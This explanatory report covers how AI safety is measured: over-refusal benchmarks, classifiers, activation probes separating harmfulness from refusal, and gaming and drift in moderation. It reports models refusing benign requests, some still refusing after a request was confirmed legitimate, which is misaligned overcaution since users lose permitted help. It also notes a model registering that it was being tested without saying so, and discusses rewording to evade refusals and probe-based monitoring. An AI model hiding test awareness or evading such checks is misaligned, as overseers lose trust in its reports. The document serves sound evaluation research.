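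OpenAI's policy shaped both the training and the automated safety labels, so a model could score well by learning the policy's blind spots. As a partial check, human reviewers who hadn't seen the policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe or borderline safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. In the controlled pair, the safety figures were 90% for the safe-completion model and 87% for the other, and reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%.

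### Matched pairs and over-refusal

A chatbot can be perfectly safe by refusing everything, so safety scores mean little without a measure of over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, was an early measure, with 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. When asked how to "blow up a balloon", one version of the language model Llama 2 called the question "not meaningful". The researchers attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models were too sensitive to particular words.

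Suppose someone asks a model how to blow up a balloon and then how to blow up a bridge. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the phrase "blow up", but it would get a perfect score on a test containing only dangerous requests. A model that answers both fails to detect the dangerous request. A model that answers only the first isn't relying on the phrase alone.

Passing a matched-pair test doesn't prove that a model has recognised the conduct. It could still be relying on wording, having learned which objects, such as "balloon" or "bridge", go with which verbs. Using a larger variety of pairs makes this less likely. But no matched pair can be built for a truly dual-use request, because the safe and unsafe versions are the same text.

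Newer benchmarks have extended the method to AI agents, which act by calling software tools. An agent may do no harm only because it is incompetent, so *Lumen-bench* (2026) pairs each harmful task with a benign one that uses the same tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 benign tasks and took no harmful action in the paired ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 took no harmful action either, but completed only 61 of the benign tasks. Across all the models, 525 of the 2,987 apparently safe results (18%) came from pairs in which the model failed the benign task. When models completed the benign task, they took the harmful action in the paired task about 10% of the time.

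*BioFirewall* (2026) compared how Claude models handled toxin and benign sequences when screening biological designs. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the benign sequences. Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxins (76%) and far fewer benign sequences (7%). Haiku 4.5 never refused to engage, which would look ideal in a test that measured only over-refusal, but it didn't flag any of the toxins.

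### Over-refusal in current models

Models now do so well on the older over-refusal tests that the scores hardly distinguish them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found these tests close to saturated across six models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports similarly low over-refusal rates on the company's own test, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages.

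| | Benign requests refused, no added instructions | Benign requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmless answers to harmful requests, no added instructions | Harmless answers to harmful requests, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Anthropic gives the model on Claude.ai, its consumer site, standing instructions that include safety rules. For Fable 5.1, these instructions cut harmful answers from 5.3% to 0.5% and raised refusals of benign requests from none to about one in 300. That looks like a good trade, at least for requests like those in the test.

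But Anthropic ran these tests without the separate classifiers that guard Fable in production. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of the earlier Fable 5 with its classifiers running. The testing company Artificial Analysis got answers from the weaker model on about 8% of its general tasks, and another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards, but a refusal rate measured without the classifiers still doesn't show how often the whole system will block users.

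Over-refusal is also much higher in some agent tasks. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) gave seven models 84 benign tasks each and counted how often they still refused after the request was confirmed as legitimate. Opus 5 refused 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol 14% and MiniMax-M3 51%. With so few tasks, the margin of error for Opus is about 10 percentage points, far too small to explain the difference from its 0.09% in Anthropic's test. The benchmark is about social engineering, or tricking someone into helping with an attack, so the benign tasks presumably looked like scams. It is sensible to hesitate over such a task, but refusing after confirmation is harder to defend.

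In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless spoken requests that sounded harmful. Average refusal rates fell for every model when the researchers also described the background in text. The models had apparently made poor use of context that was already in the recording.

### Partial answers

Safe completion complicates these measurements because many of its answers are neither full compliance nor refusal. GPT-5 begins its reply to the fireworks question with "Sorry" and declines to give figures, then recommends safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers.

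Benchmarks would classify that reply in different ways. The grading prompt used in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts a reply that offers alternatives without an answer as an "indirect refusal". The five-step scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) would probably put it on the second step, as a soft or partial refusal. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal models, looks for phrases such as "sorry" in the first 20 characters. A manual check found that this method worked on the benchmark's own data, but it would miss all the help that comes later in GPT-5's fireworks reply.

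The opposite mistake also occurs. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an automated grader recorded low refusal rates for Anthropic's models on dangerous requests. The models had directed people to support services without plainly refusing, and the grader counted this as engaging with the request. A company's over-refusal or safety figures could therefore change when it switches graders, even if its chatbot stays the same.

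A partial answer can also give away too much. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request, particularly about illegal drugs, but then gave related practical detail. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and the grading was deliberately strict. Still, a grader that read only the refusal would have missed the detail.

Some researchers prefer to keep firm refusals and improve the response that follows. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and constructive alternatives without changing when the system refuses. That should make refusals more useful, but the system still has to decide which requests to refuse.

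### Classifiers that read both sides

A separate classifier can also judge answers, but an answer may be impossible to understand without its question. "Yes, the second one" could refer to a paint colour or to the stronger of two poisons.

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples generated from a written set of rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version assessed inputs and outputs separately, while the new version uses an "exchange" classifier that assesses the model's output together with the user's request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the accompanying paper, describes this as evaluating responses in their full conversational context.

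The first version raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. Like OpenAI's classifiers, it works in two stages, so a false alarm at the lightweight first stage uses some computing power but doesn't block the user.

As with coded posts, mistaken refusals can still outnumber correct ones when dangerous queries are rare. If 10 in every 100,000 queries were dangerous and the system refused all of them along with 50 harmless ones, five out of six refusals would be mistakes. The error rate also depends on what counts as harmless. Fable's biology safeguards deliberately cover a margin of requests that Anthropic considers very likely benign, so a low error rate for one system is little guide to the rate for another with broader rules.

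A classifier that reads the whole conversation can also look for misconduct by the user, however the model answered. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), models label a conversation as harmful if either the intent or the content meets a written definition. If a man asks for help harassing a former colleague and the chatbot refuses, the conversation can still count as harassment. But this rule requires the classifier to judge intent again, with the uncertainty that safe completion was meant to avoid.

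### Harm that the answer doesn't contain

Some answers are dangerous only when certain people use them. A letter asking an estranged wife to meet and talk is harmless from most husbands, but not from one under a restraining order. Conversely, a licensed fireworks technician gets the same limited reply as a stranger, though she could safely use the full one.

OpenAI has partly returned to judging the person. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Astra also applies the limits for users under 18 more consistently. OpenAI says Astra improved on both unsafe requests and unnecessary refusals, including in cases where the danger came from the broader context rather than an explicit request. These measures can protect people whom a single standard for answers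 would miss, but they depend on OpenAI flagging the right users.

Other harms depend on what the user does with the answer. In Anthropic's tests of influence operations, Fable 5.1 helped write legitimate campaign messages but declined to produce the posting schedule or the fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. It could distinguish them because the request included the deception. If someone asks only for the messages, the answer doesn't show whether one account or fifty will publish them.

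Answers that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose a man asks in separate conversations when an office closes, which nearby gyms are open late, and which streets between them are quiet. Together, the answers could help him follow a woman home. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't detect this, however accurately it judges each one.

Anthropic retains data for 30 days, which Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes as meant partly to catch abuse spread over several requests. This could reveal the man's questions if he asked them all within a month from one account. Finding them would also mean examining everyone else's ordinary questions about offices, gyms and streets, and most of those people were planning their own walk home.

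## Whether a model's internal representation of harm survives rewording

A chatbot that refuses a plain request but answers a reframed one may no longer register the harm, or it may register the harm and still not refuse. Registering harm here means only that the model's internal activity resembles its activity on other harmful requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains that the first problem calls for more or better safety examples, while the second calls for a better link between the internal signal and refusal. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two problems, because the model answers in both cases.

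### How researchers read activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. The list marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper.

To find a direction for harmfulness in that space, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other:

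v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They can then measure how far a new request lies along v. A linear probe, a simple classifier, works similarly. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Probes show that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs and seeing whether its output changes.

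Suppose a model has only two activations, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, and refuses whenever the second is above 5.

| Request | Harmfulness | Refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam script, plain request | 8 | 7 | Refuses |
| Scam script, first rewording | 2 | 1 | Answers |
| Scam script, second rewording | 8 | 2 | Answers |
| How to kill a frozen computer program | 1 | 6 | Refuses |
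| Cake recipe | 1 | 1 | Answers |

Both rewordings get an answer, but a probe that flags harmfulness above 5 would still catch the second.

The two axes are easy to mix up. Subtracting the cake recipe from the plain scam request gives (7, 6), which is almost as much refusal as harmfulness. Subtracting the question about the frozen program, which the model wrongly refused, gives (7, 1), which is almost all harmfulness. Researchers compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine with the harmfulness axis is 0.76 for (7, 6) and 0.99 for (7, 1). A model's mistakes are therefore the most useful cases for separating harmfulness from refusal.

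### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that each of 13 open chat models had a single direction in its activations that mediated refusal. Other researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption on chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using the models' mistakes.

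Zhao and colleagues read model activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes markers that the chat software adds after the user's words. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped requests by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

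Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions did different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". A model normally answers "No" when the request is about baking a cake. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

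The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence than the result for the harmfulness direction, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction works by directly eliciting such words. It would therefore favour "No" even if it also made the request seem more harmful. The harmfulness direction also produces refusals, yet here it moved the model away from "No".

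For some reworded requests that the models answered, the refusal signal fell but the harmfulness signal stayed high. But *HARC* (2026) found rewordings for which both signals fell while the model read the request and at least partly returned as it wrote the answer.

Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harmfulness signal. It flagged 75% of the persuasively phrased harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta, flagged 17.8%. Those requests were all harmful, so the figures don't show how many harmless requests the detector would flag.

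Other work supports the separation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3. The model went from refusing 25% of test requests to refusing none, but its performance on moral judgements hardly changed. Its representation of moral content had formed during pretraining, when a model learns from general text, while the refusal direction mostly appeared in later training. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, could separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, including some that had only been pretrained and some whose refusals had been edited out.

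*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a probe at the best layer of Codestral-Mamba-7B, a model for writing code, perfectly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The model still rarely refused any of them, and strengthening its refusal direction produced garbled text before it produced a refusal.

### Probes that fail on new requests

A probe can score well on requests similar to its training data without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test requests from the same datasets as the training requests. On two new sets of harmful requests, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points, and one probe detected none of the requests in one set.

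To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the sentence pattern, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the pattern too. The table shows the probes' accuracy on requests from the AdvBench dataset.

| Model | Original harmful requests | Harmless, same pattern | Harmless, paraphrased |
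|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the harmless requests that kept the old pattern. Across all the datasets in this test, accuracy was 63 to 91 points lower than on the originals. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, so the probes needed to learn little beyond word patterns to score well on it.

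The replacement test has a flaw. GPT-4o was instructed to choose substitutes that sounded or looked like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", which looks a lot like algospeak. A model that can read past a misspelling might still represent the phrase as money laundering, in which case it would be understandable that the probe flagged it. Paraphrasing probably removed both the resemblance to the original words and the sentence pattern, so the recovery in the last column doesn't show which of the two had triggered the probe.

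The failure on new harmful requests doesn't have this problem, but it may partly reflect the training data. The harmful examples were mostly questions, while the harmless ones were mostly instructions, like the requests in AdvBench. A better mixture might improve the probe. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that its detector, which also uses a model's internal states, generalised to new benchmarks better than open safety classifiers did.

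Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, and the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100% of the time. The probes had therefore missed the models' ability to recognise the harm. The paper criticises probes as instruments, so it doesn't contradict the claim that a model can register harm and answer anyway.

But it does weaken the evidence for that claim, because researchers compute harmfulness directions from similar sets of examples. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found in a control experiment that the last token of the instruction, which might be only a question mark, explained the harmfulness readings in 71 of 75 training runs. Steering experiments can show that pushing a model along a direction changes its judgement, but this only partly answers the objection, because ordinary requests may differ along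 that direction for reasons unrelated to harm.

### Other languages, slang and fiction

A harmfulness reading taken inside a model seems to survive ordinary rewording fairly well. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracked this reading through the layers of four models. For harmful requests, it started near zero, rose through the middle layers and ended high. For harmless requests, it did not rise steadily. The pattern held across paraphrases and kinds of harm.

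There is also evidence that a model's representation of harm survives translation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in one multilingual model, the harmfulness directions for English and several Indic languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to these directions, so the model could detect harm in all these languages and still refuse more often in some than in others. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) makes the same argument for 23 languages.

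Refusal transfers less reliably across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal direction for Belarusian closely matched the English one, while the direction for Bashkir was almost at right angles to the English one at the same layer. The Bashkir signal peaked five to ten layers later. A company that placed its probe at the best layer for English could wrongly conclude that the model had no refusal signal in Bashkir.

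Researchers have studied slang much less. The closest work is *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which measures how much of the English "refusal direction" remains when harmful requests are translated literally and when they are adapted to the local culture. But it computes that direction by subtracting the model's representations of safe requests from those of harmful ones, so the result may mix harm with refusal, like (7, 6) in the toy example. A low reading could mean that the model didn't represent the request as harmful, or only that it was less likely to refuse.

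*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) places refusal downstream of the character a model adopts. This could help explain why a role or fictional story changes what a model refuses, but it doesn't show whether the model still represents the harm.

A direct test would compare a model's harmfulness readings for the same request in plain and fictional form. The reading should fall when a threat is spoken by a fictional gangster, but stay high for a working method of self-injury, which fiction doesn't make safer. If the reading stayed high in every fictional setting, a company that blocked text with high readings would also block crime novels.

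### Separate directions for separate harms

A detector needs to distinguish kinds of harm to treat the threat and the method differently. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* had already found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents different harms in a shared space with one dominant direction. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, which followed Olmo 3 7B through training, also found a shared space, but the harms didn't converge on a single direction.

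Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested what remains of each harm category's direction after removing the part it shares with general harm. For example, if general harm were (1, 0) and fraud were (4, 3), the remainder would be (0, 3). They tested 11 categories in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, using pairs of requests on similar topics, such as growing illegal cannabis and growing tomatoes in a hidden room.

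Adding the remainder for either hate and harassment or adult content made all three models much more likely to call a harmless request harmful. For about half the categories, the remainder had little or no effect, so it may represent the subject rather than the harm. The categories ranked similarly across models for harmfulness but less similarly for refusal. In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate raised the rate of harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1% of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised the rate of harm judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time.

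These mismatches suggest that the remainders contain more than refusal. But Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. This selection mixes harmfulness with refusal again, and it excludes harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, which matter most for reframing.

The categories are also too broad to address the problem of fiction. "Physical harm" includes both self-harm and making weapons, and no category separates encouragement of self-harm from methods. Even a narrower direction may apply to only part of a model. For posts about self-harm, *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that directions from neighbouring layers had cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, but those from the first and last thirds of the network had similarities of only 0.14 to 0.38.

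### Turning activations into text

A probe tests only for the properties its designers chose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool developed at Anthropic. One language model turns activations into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, though the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

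In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The tool's descriptions can also include traits the model has inferred about the user, such as occupation. For a reframed request, a description might show that the model has classed the user as a distressed teenager rather than a novelist. This would be useful to a reviewer, although it would still be the model's guess about the user.

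In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had turned towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Lindsey is concerned with misbehaviour by models, so the update is only indirect evidence about detecting misuse by users.

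### What a stable reading would show

If a harmfulness direction passed all of Wang and colleagues' controls and gave the same readings in every language, in slang and in fiction, it would show that the model groups new requests the way the people who labelled the training examples would have. A company could then stop worrying about many changes of wording, which would be an improvement over a list of banned words.

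The labels could still be wrong about which conduct is harmful. Park and colleagues' 11 categories include political campaigning and tailored financial advice, and one of their harmful examples asks for a plan to put the user's entire savings into a single meme stock. That is a terrible financial plan, but many people wouldn't class the request with identity theft. A direction learned from such examples could be stable under rewording and still not match a platform's policy on harm.

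Labels can also miss harm. If 200 of 1,000 requests come from people who intend to misuse the answer, reviewers who see only the text might label 160 requests harmful and be right about 120. A probe that reproduces their labels perfectly would detect intended misuse with 60% recall and 75% precision. If rewording or translating a request never changes the probe's reading, it will make the same mistakes in every language.

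More careful labelling could correct some of those mistakes, but not the ones where people with different intentions send the same text. Identical text sent to the same model in a new chat produces essentially the same activations, so a probe can't distinguish a security researcher from a thief either.

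## Gaming, drift and looping effects compared across the cases

Most people in the earlier cases adapted by respelling tags, replacing words, stating a purpose or showing a passport, and companies changed their software and rules in response. Researchers explain such exchanges in three main ways. Gaming means that people change whatever the classifier checks because they benefit from doing so. Drift means that a classifier alters the data it will later judge, whatever people's reasons for adapting. In Hacking's looping effects, people themselves change because of how others classify them, and the classification then has to be revised.

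### Gaming

Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave strategic classification its usual form in 2016. A person has features x, such as the words in a post, and can change them to x′ at a cost of c(x, x′). If f(x′) is what the classifier's decision is worth to that person, they pick the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Suppose a filter hides every post that contains the plain name of an eating disorder, and being shown is worth 10 points to anyone who posts. Someone who promotes the disorder to a circle of insiders loses 1 point by switching to a code word, since the insiders already know it. A charity that offers help loses 12, more than it gains from being shown, because the strangers it wants to reach search for the plain name and writing in code makes a charity look disreputable.

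| | Keeps the plain word | Switches to a code word |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Charity | 0 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

Insiders switch to a code word while charities keep using the word the filter blocks. If 80 insiders and 20 charities each post once, the filter starts with a precision of 80%. After 75 of the insiders switch, it hides 5 harmful posts and 20 helpful ones, so precision falls to 20% and recall falls from 100% to about 6%. The platform can add the code word to its list, but insiders will keep inventing new ones as long as doing so is worth the effort.

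The filter fails because disguise is easiest for the people it is supposed to stop. An identity check can reverse this by making access harder for them than for legitimate users. If effort and benefit are measured on the same scale and access to a powerful chatbot is worth 10, verification might take 2 units of effort for an employed security researcher and 15 for an attacker, who has to forge or steal an identity. Only the researcher applies. But a student who would need months to collect the right credentials might need 11 units and stay out as well.

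In most of this research, people's conduct is fixed and only their data change. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, lets people choose how to behave. In Penn's model, a person behaves well if

r × Δ ≥ γ

where γ is what good behaviour costs them, r is the value of a favourable decision, and Δ is how much good behaviour raises their chance of getting one. With the word filter, Δ is zero. A post in code gets through whether its writer encourages starvation or describes her recovery, and a post with the plain word disappears in both cases. The filter therefore gives people a reason to change their words and no reason to change their conduct.

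Penn also shows that a more accurate classifier can make people behave worse. In one example, the best ordinary rule rewards people whose signals suggest good behaviour. About 81% of people then behave well, and the rule classifies 78.7% of all people correctly. A perverse rule that rewards only people with very bad signals classifies 80.1% correctly, because it leads 87% of people to behave badly and then denies the reward to nearly everyone. No platform would choose the perverse rule on purpose, but one that compared the two on accuracy alone would pick it.

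### Drift

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a company uses. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys what happens without that assumption. In the paper, D(θ) denotes the data that appear after a company deploys a model with settings θ. The notation doesn't specify why the data change. People may be gaming the model, or they may have left the platform because of it.

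*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples of predictions that change outcomes. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that prevents it. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. A word filter can likewise change how reliably a word signals harm. The word becomes a less reliable signal when insiders abandon it, and a more reliable one if the filter drives away the charities instead.

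In the popular version of the pessimistic case, known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Companies usually respond to drift by retraining on new data. Whether their estimates settle down depends on how strongly people react to the retrained classifier. Suppose a company builds its classifier on the estimate that a share p of the posts containing some word are harmful, and that people posting harmful content avoid the word more as p rises, so that the true share next month is 0.8 − 0.6p. A company that starts with an estimate of 80% and retrains every month will find 32%, then 61%, 44% and 54%, and will end up close to 50%, where the estimate matches the share found the next month.

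If people react more strongly and the true share is 1 − p, the same company finds 20%, then 80%, then 20% again, and never settles. An assumption of 50% would still confirm itself, but retraining doesn't reach it. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that a self-confirming prediction exists whenever outcomes respond continuously to predictions, but their result doesn't provide a way to find it.

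Perdomo and colleagues supplied a condition in 2020, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain. Retraining converges if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. γ (unrelated to Penn's γ) measures how sharply the model's error rises as its settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the corrections made in training. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, the distance after three rounds is at most an eighth of the original. If it is 1 or more, convergence is no longer guaranteed, although retraining may still settle.

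The theorem also assumes an error function with a single, well-defined lowest point. The error functions of large neural networks generally don't have one, so the theorem applies to modern moderation systems mainly by analogy.

A stable classifier isn't necessarily a good one. At 50%, the classifier in the example is right about one word but doesn't account for the harmful posts that have moved to another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models produce never contradict them. They also point out that a company can reduce its errors by steering people instead of learning about them. For instance, a platform could make support groups so unwelcome that they leave, which would give its classifier fewer difficult posts to classify.

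Some drift has nothing to do with classifiers. Fybish and Susnjak separate changes that a model causes from changes that would have happened anyway, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. Children's slang would also have changed anyway, so a phrase like "let him cook" would confuse moderators even if no platform had ever tried to detect bullying.

### Looping effects

In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) describes people as moving targets for the psychiatrists and social scientists who study them. Investigators classify people, the classification changes them, and the investigators then have to revise what they thought they knew.

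Hacking's easiest example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and their patients at first had the two or three personalities that the doctors expected. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities had become part of the standard description of the condition. In 1986 Hacking confidently wrote that people with multiple personalities would never have their own bars, as gay people did, but in 1991 he visited one.

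A name doesn't have this effect by itself. Hacking lists five elements that interact: the classification, the people classified, the institutions that deal with them, the beliefs that circulate about them, and the experts who produce those beliefs. Vesterinen (2021) notes in *Identifying the Explanatory Domain of the Looping Effect* that Hacking's 1995 essay "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" traced people's reactions mainly to the values a classification carries. Most people react to a label that makes them sound sick or wicked.

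Child abuse is Hacking's example of a harm category that changed as people applied it. Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, dates the idea to discussions among paediatricians in Denver around 1960 and its public debut to 1961. It referred at first to battered babies, but doctors, lawmakers and social workers soon extended it. A 1991 summary of Hacking's work describes the idea as "in constant flux" for thirty years. According to Lambert (2006), in *Hacking and Human Kinds*, the older notion of cruelty to children had not included sexual abuse. Reported cases in the United States rose from the low thousands to over a million in less than twenty years.

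Adults had beaten and raped children long before 1961, as Hacking acknowledges, and he considers the new public attention to this abuse extremely valuable. The rise in reports can't show how much abuse itself increased, because the definition had widened and far more people were looking. But the category changed people. Some adults came to understand their own childhoods as abuse, in terms that nobody had when they were children.

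Most of the pressure on this category came from professionals and campaigners, and much less came from abusers changing their behaviour. The category is therefore a better model for changes in platform policy, where lawsuits and campaign groups also play a part, than for algospeak.

### Dogs, microbes and people who pretend

Hacking once held that looping separates the human sciences from the natural ones, because quarks and horses don't respond to what people call them. The philosopher Rachel Cooper objected, and so did Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*. Khalidi's main example is the dog. People picked out some wolves as tamer and bred from them, which produced new kinds of animal and eventually new labels such as "golden retriever". Bacteria evolve in response to the drugs doctors use against them, and doctors then reclassify the bacteria.

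Hacking had responded to the microbe example by saying that microbes don't know what people are doing to them. Khalidi answers that Hacking's own human examples don't always require such knowledge. For example, refugees who speak no English may acquire the traits officials expect of them because of how institutions treat the group.

In Vesterinen's summary, Allen replies that human beings can fake membership of a kind (bacteria cannot) or be wrong about it, which makes their reactions harder to predict and correct.

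People can evade moderation without meaning to. A misspelled tag can spread much as a resistant strain does: blocked spellings disappear from search, the surviving ones attract readers, and newcomers copy them without having heard of a ban. But someone who falsely tells a chatbot that a request is for a novel has to understand what the chatbot will accept.

Tsou (2025) renews the criticism that looping is a poor way to distinguish the two groups of sciences. But by 2006 Hacking himself had rejected the idea that "interactive kinds" form a distinct class. He still held that classifications change people, and only that claim matters here.

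### Whether avoiding a label is enough

People with multiple personalities took on the classification, while users of algospeak are trying to escape one. Hacking allows for both responses, asking in 1999 how people make themselves up by acting in ways that "conform to, or stay away from, powerful classifications". Khalidi describes a loop driven entirely by rejection. Experts introduce the label "child abuser", and some of the people given it reject it and change their behaviour, so they no longer fit the category.

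But people can avoid that label in two ways. One father stops hitting his son. Another starts hitting him where the bruises won't show. Only the first has become a different kind of parent, and most algospeak resembles the second, in that the signs change and the conduct continues. (In much of it there was no harmful conduct to begin with.)

Vesterinen similarly distinguishes mere reactions to a label from changes in the behaviour it describes, using an example from Hacking. After psychiatrists made hearing voices central to the diagnosis of schizophrenia, patients reacted to the stigma of the diagnosis by no longer reporting voices, and psychiatrists then gave the symptom less weight. The content of the voices also changed, which was a change in the condition itself.

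Vesterinen also distinguishes congruent feedback, in which people find a classification fitting and grow closer to it, from incongruent feedback, in which they find it wrong or insulting and act against it. He cites research in which people with anorexia tended to deny their label vigorously, while people with bulimia found theirs more natural. Both reactions appeared on Instagram, where some users had called themselves "proanorexia" before any moderator did, and others wrote "not-pro-anything" in their profiles.

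So a loop requires the classification to change in response to people's behavior, but it doesn't require anyone to embrace the classification. It also matters whether the detector or the policy changes. When TikTok's software began to recognize "sewer slide" as meaning suicide, the detector changed but the harm category didn't, so this was drift followed by an update. When China's regulator began to treat distorted wording as misconduct in its own right, it created a new category out of the methods people had used to escape the old ones. Every user who had been respelling words to stay out of trouble could now fall under it. This is the clearest loop in any of the cases, even though users were only trying to avoid the existing categories.

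### The cases side by side

In the table, "real" means that the company or government had published the rule or openly enforced it.

| Case | Who adapted | Rule | What changed | How the classifier's owner responded | Best account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating-disorder hashtags | People posting about eating disorders, some of them promoting them | Real | Words, perhaps the community | Instagram blocked searches and later offered more help | Gaming |
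| "Unalive" | Mostly people discussing death and mental health | Unproven, and TikTok denies it | Words, including everyday speech | TikTok learned some other code words | Gaming at first, now none |
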